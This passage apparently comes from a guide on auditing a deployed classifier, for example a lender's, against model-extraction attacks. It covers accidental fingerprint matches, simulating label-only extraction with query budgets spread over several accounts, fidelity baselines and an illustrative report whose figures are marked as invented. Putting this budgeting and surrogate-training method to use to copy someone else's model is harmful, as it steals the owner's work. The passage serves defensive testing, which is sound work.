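Owners also need to know how often unrelated models would match by accident. Chung and colleagues found that boosted-tree models built with other software shared a fairly large proportion of their own model's mistakes on a table of handwritten digits. An owner who chooses trigger rows from hard cases could therefore accuse someone who trained their own model honestly.

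### Measuring exposure

To find out how easily an attacker could copy their classifier, the owner can try the attack themselves, ideally on an offline copy so that the test doesn't clutter the service's logs. The owner can't determine this from the published results.

1. **Set the budget from the service's own limits.** At 500 queries a day, one account can send 90,000 in 180 days. An owner who thinks that one person could hold five accounts unnoticed should also test 450,000. Smaller budgets show how quickly fidelity rises.
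2. **Decide what the attacker starts with.** Useful cases are no real rows, published statistics, and a few real rows per class.
3. **Set aside recent applications as D_N** before the attack starts.
4. **Use only M's labels** to train several types of surrogate, and choose between them by cross-validation on D_S.
5. **Repeat the attack** with different starting rows and random seeds, and report the mean and the spread of the scores.

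An owner comparing several attacks can follow Magara and colleagues, who give each attack the same starting rows and random draws so that chance differences don't favour any of them. They retrain the target on every split, but an owner auditing a deployed classifier M should keep M fixed and vary only the attack. The owner does need to retrain M to compare defences, such as training with and without L2 regularisation.

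The fidelity needs at least two baselines. One is a model that always predicts M's most common label. The other is a model trained on the attacker's starting rows with their true outcomes and no queries to M, which shows how much the attacker gains from M's answers. If M refuses 5% of applicants, the lender's report might read as follows (the figures are invented):

With 90,000 label-only queries, the surrogate agreed with M on 97.1% of 1,000 new applications (95% interval 96.1% to 98.1%). Approving every application would give 95.0% agreement. The surrogate matched 36 of M's 50 refusals, or 72% (interval 60% to 84%).

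The same test can check the other defences. The owner can run the attack's queries through the detector alongside a month of real customer traffic, and count the missed attacks and false alarms. If M has a watermark, the owner can look for it in the surrogate. A low fidelity score means only that the attacks tried at that budget failed. The owner should therefore repeat the test when better attacks appear, and whenever M or the query limits change.
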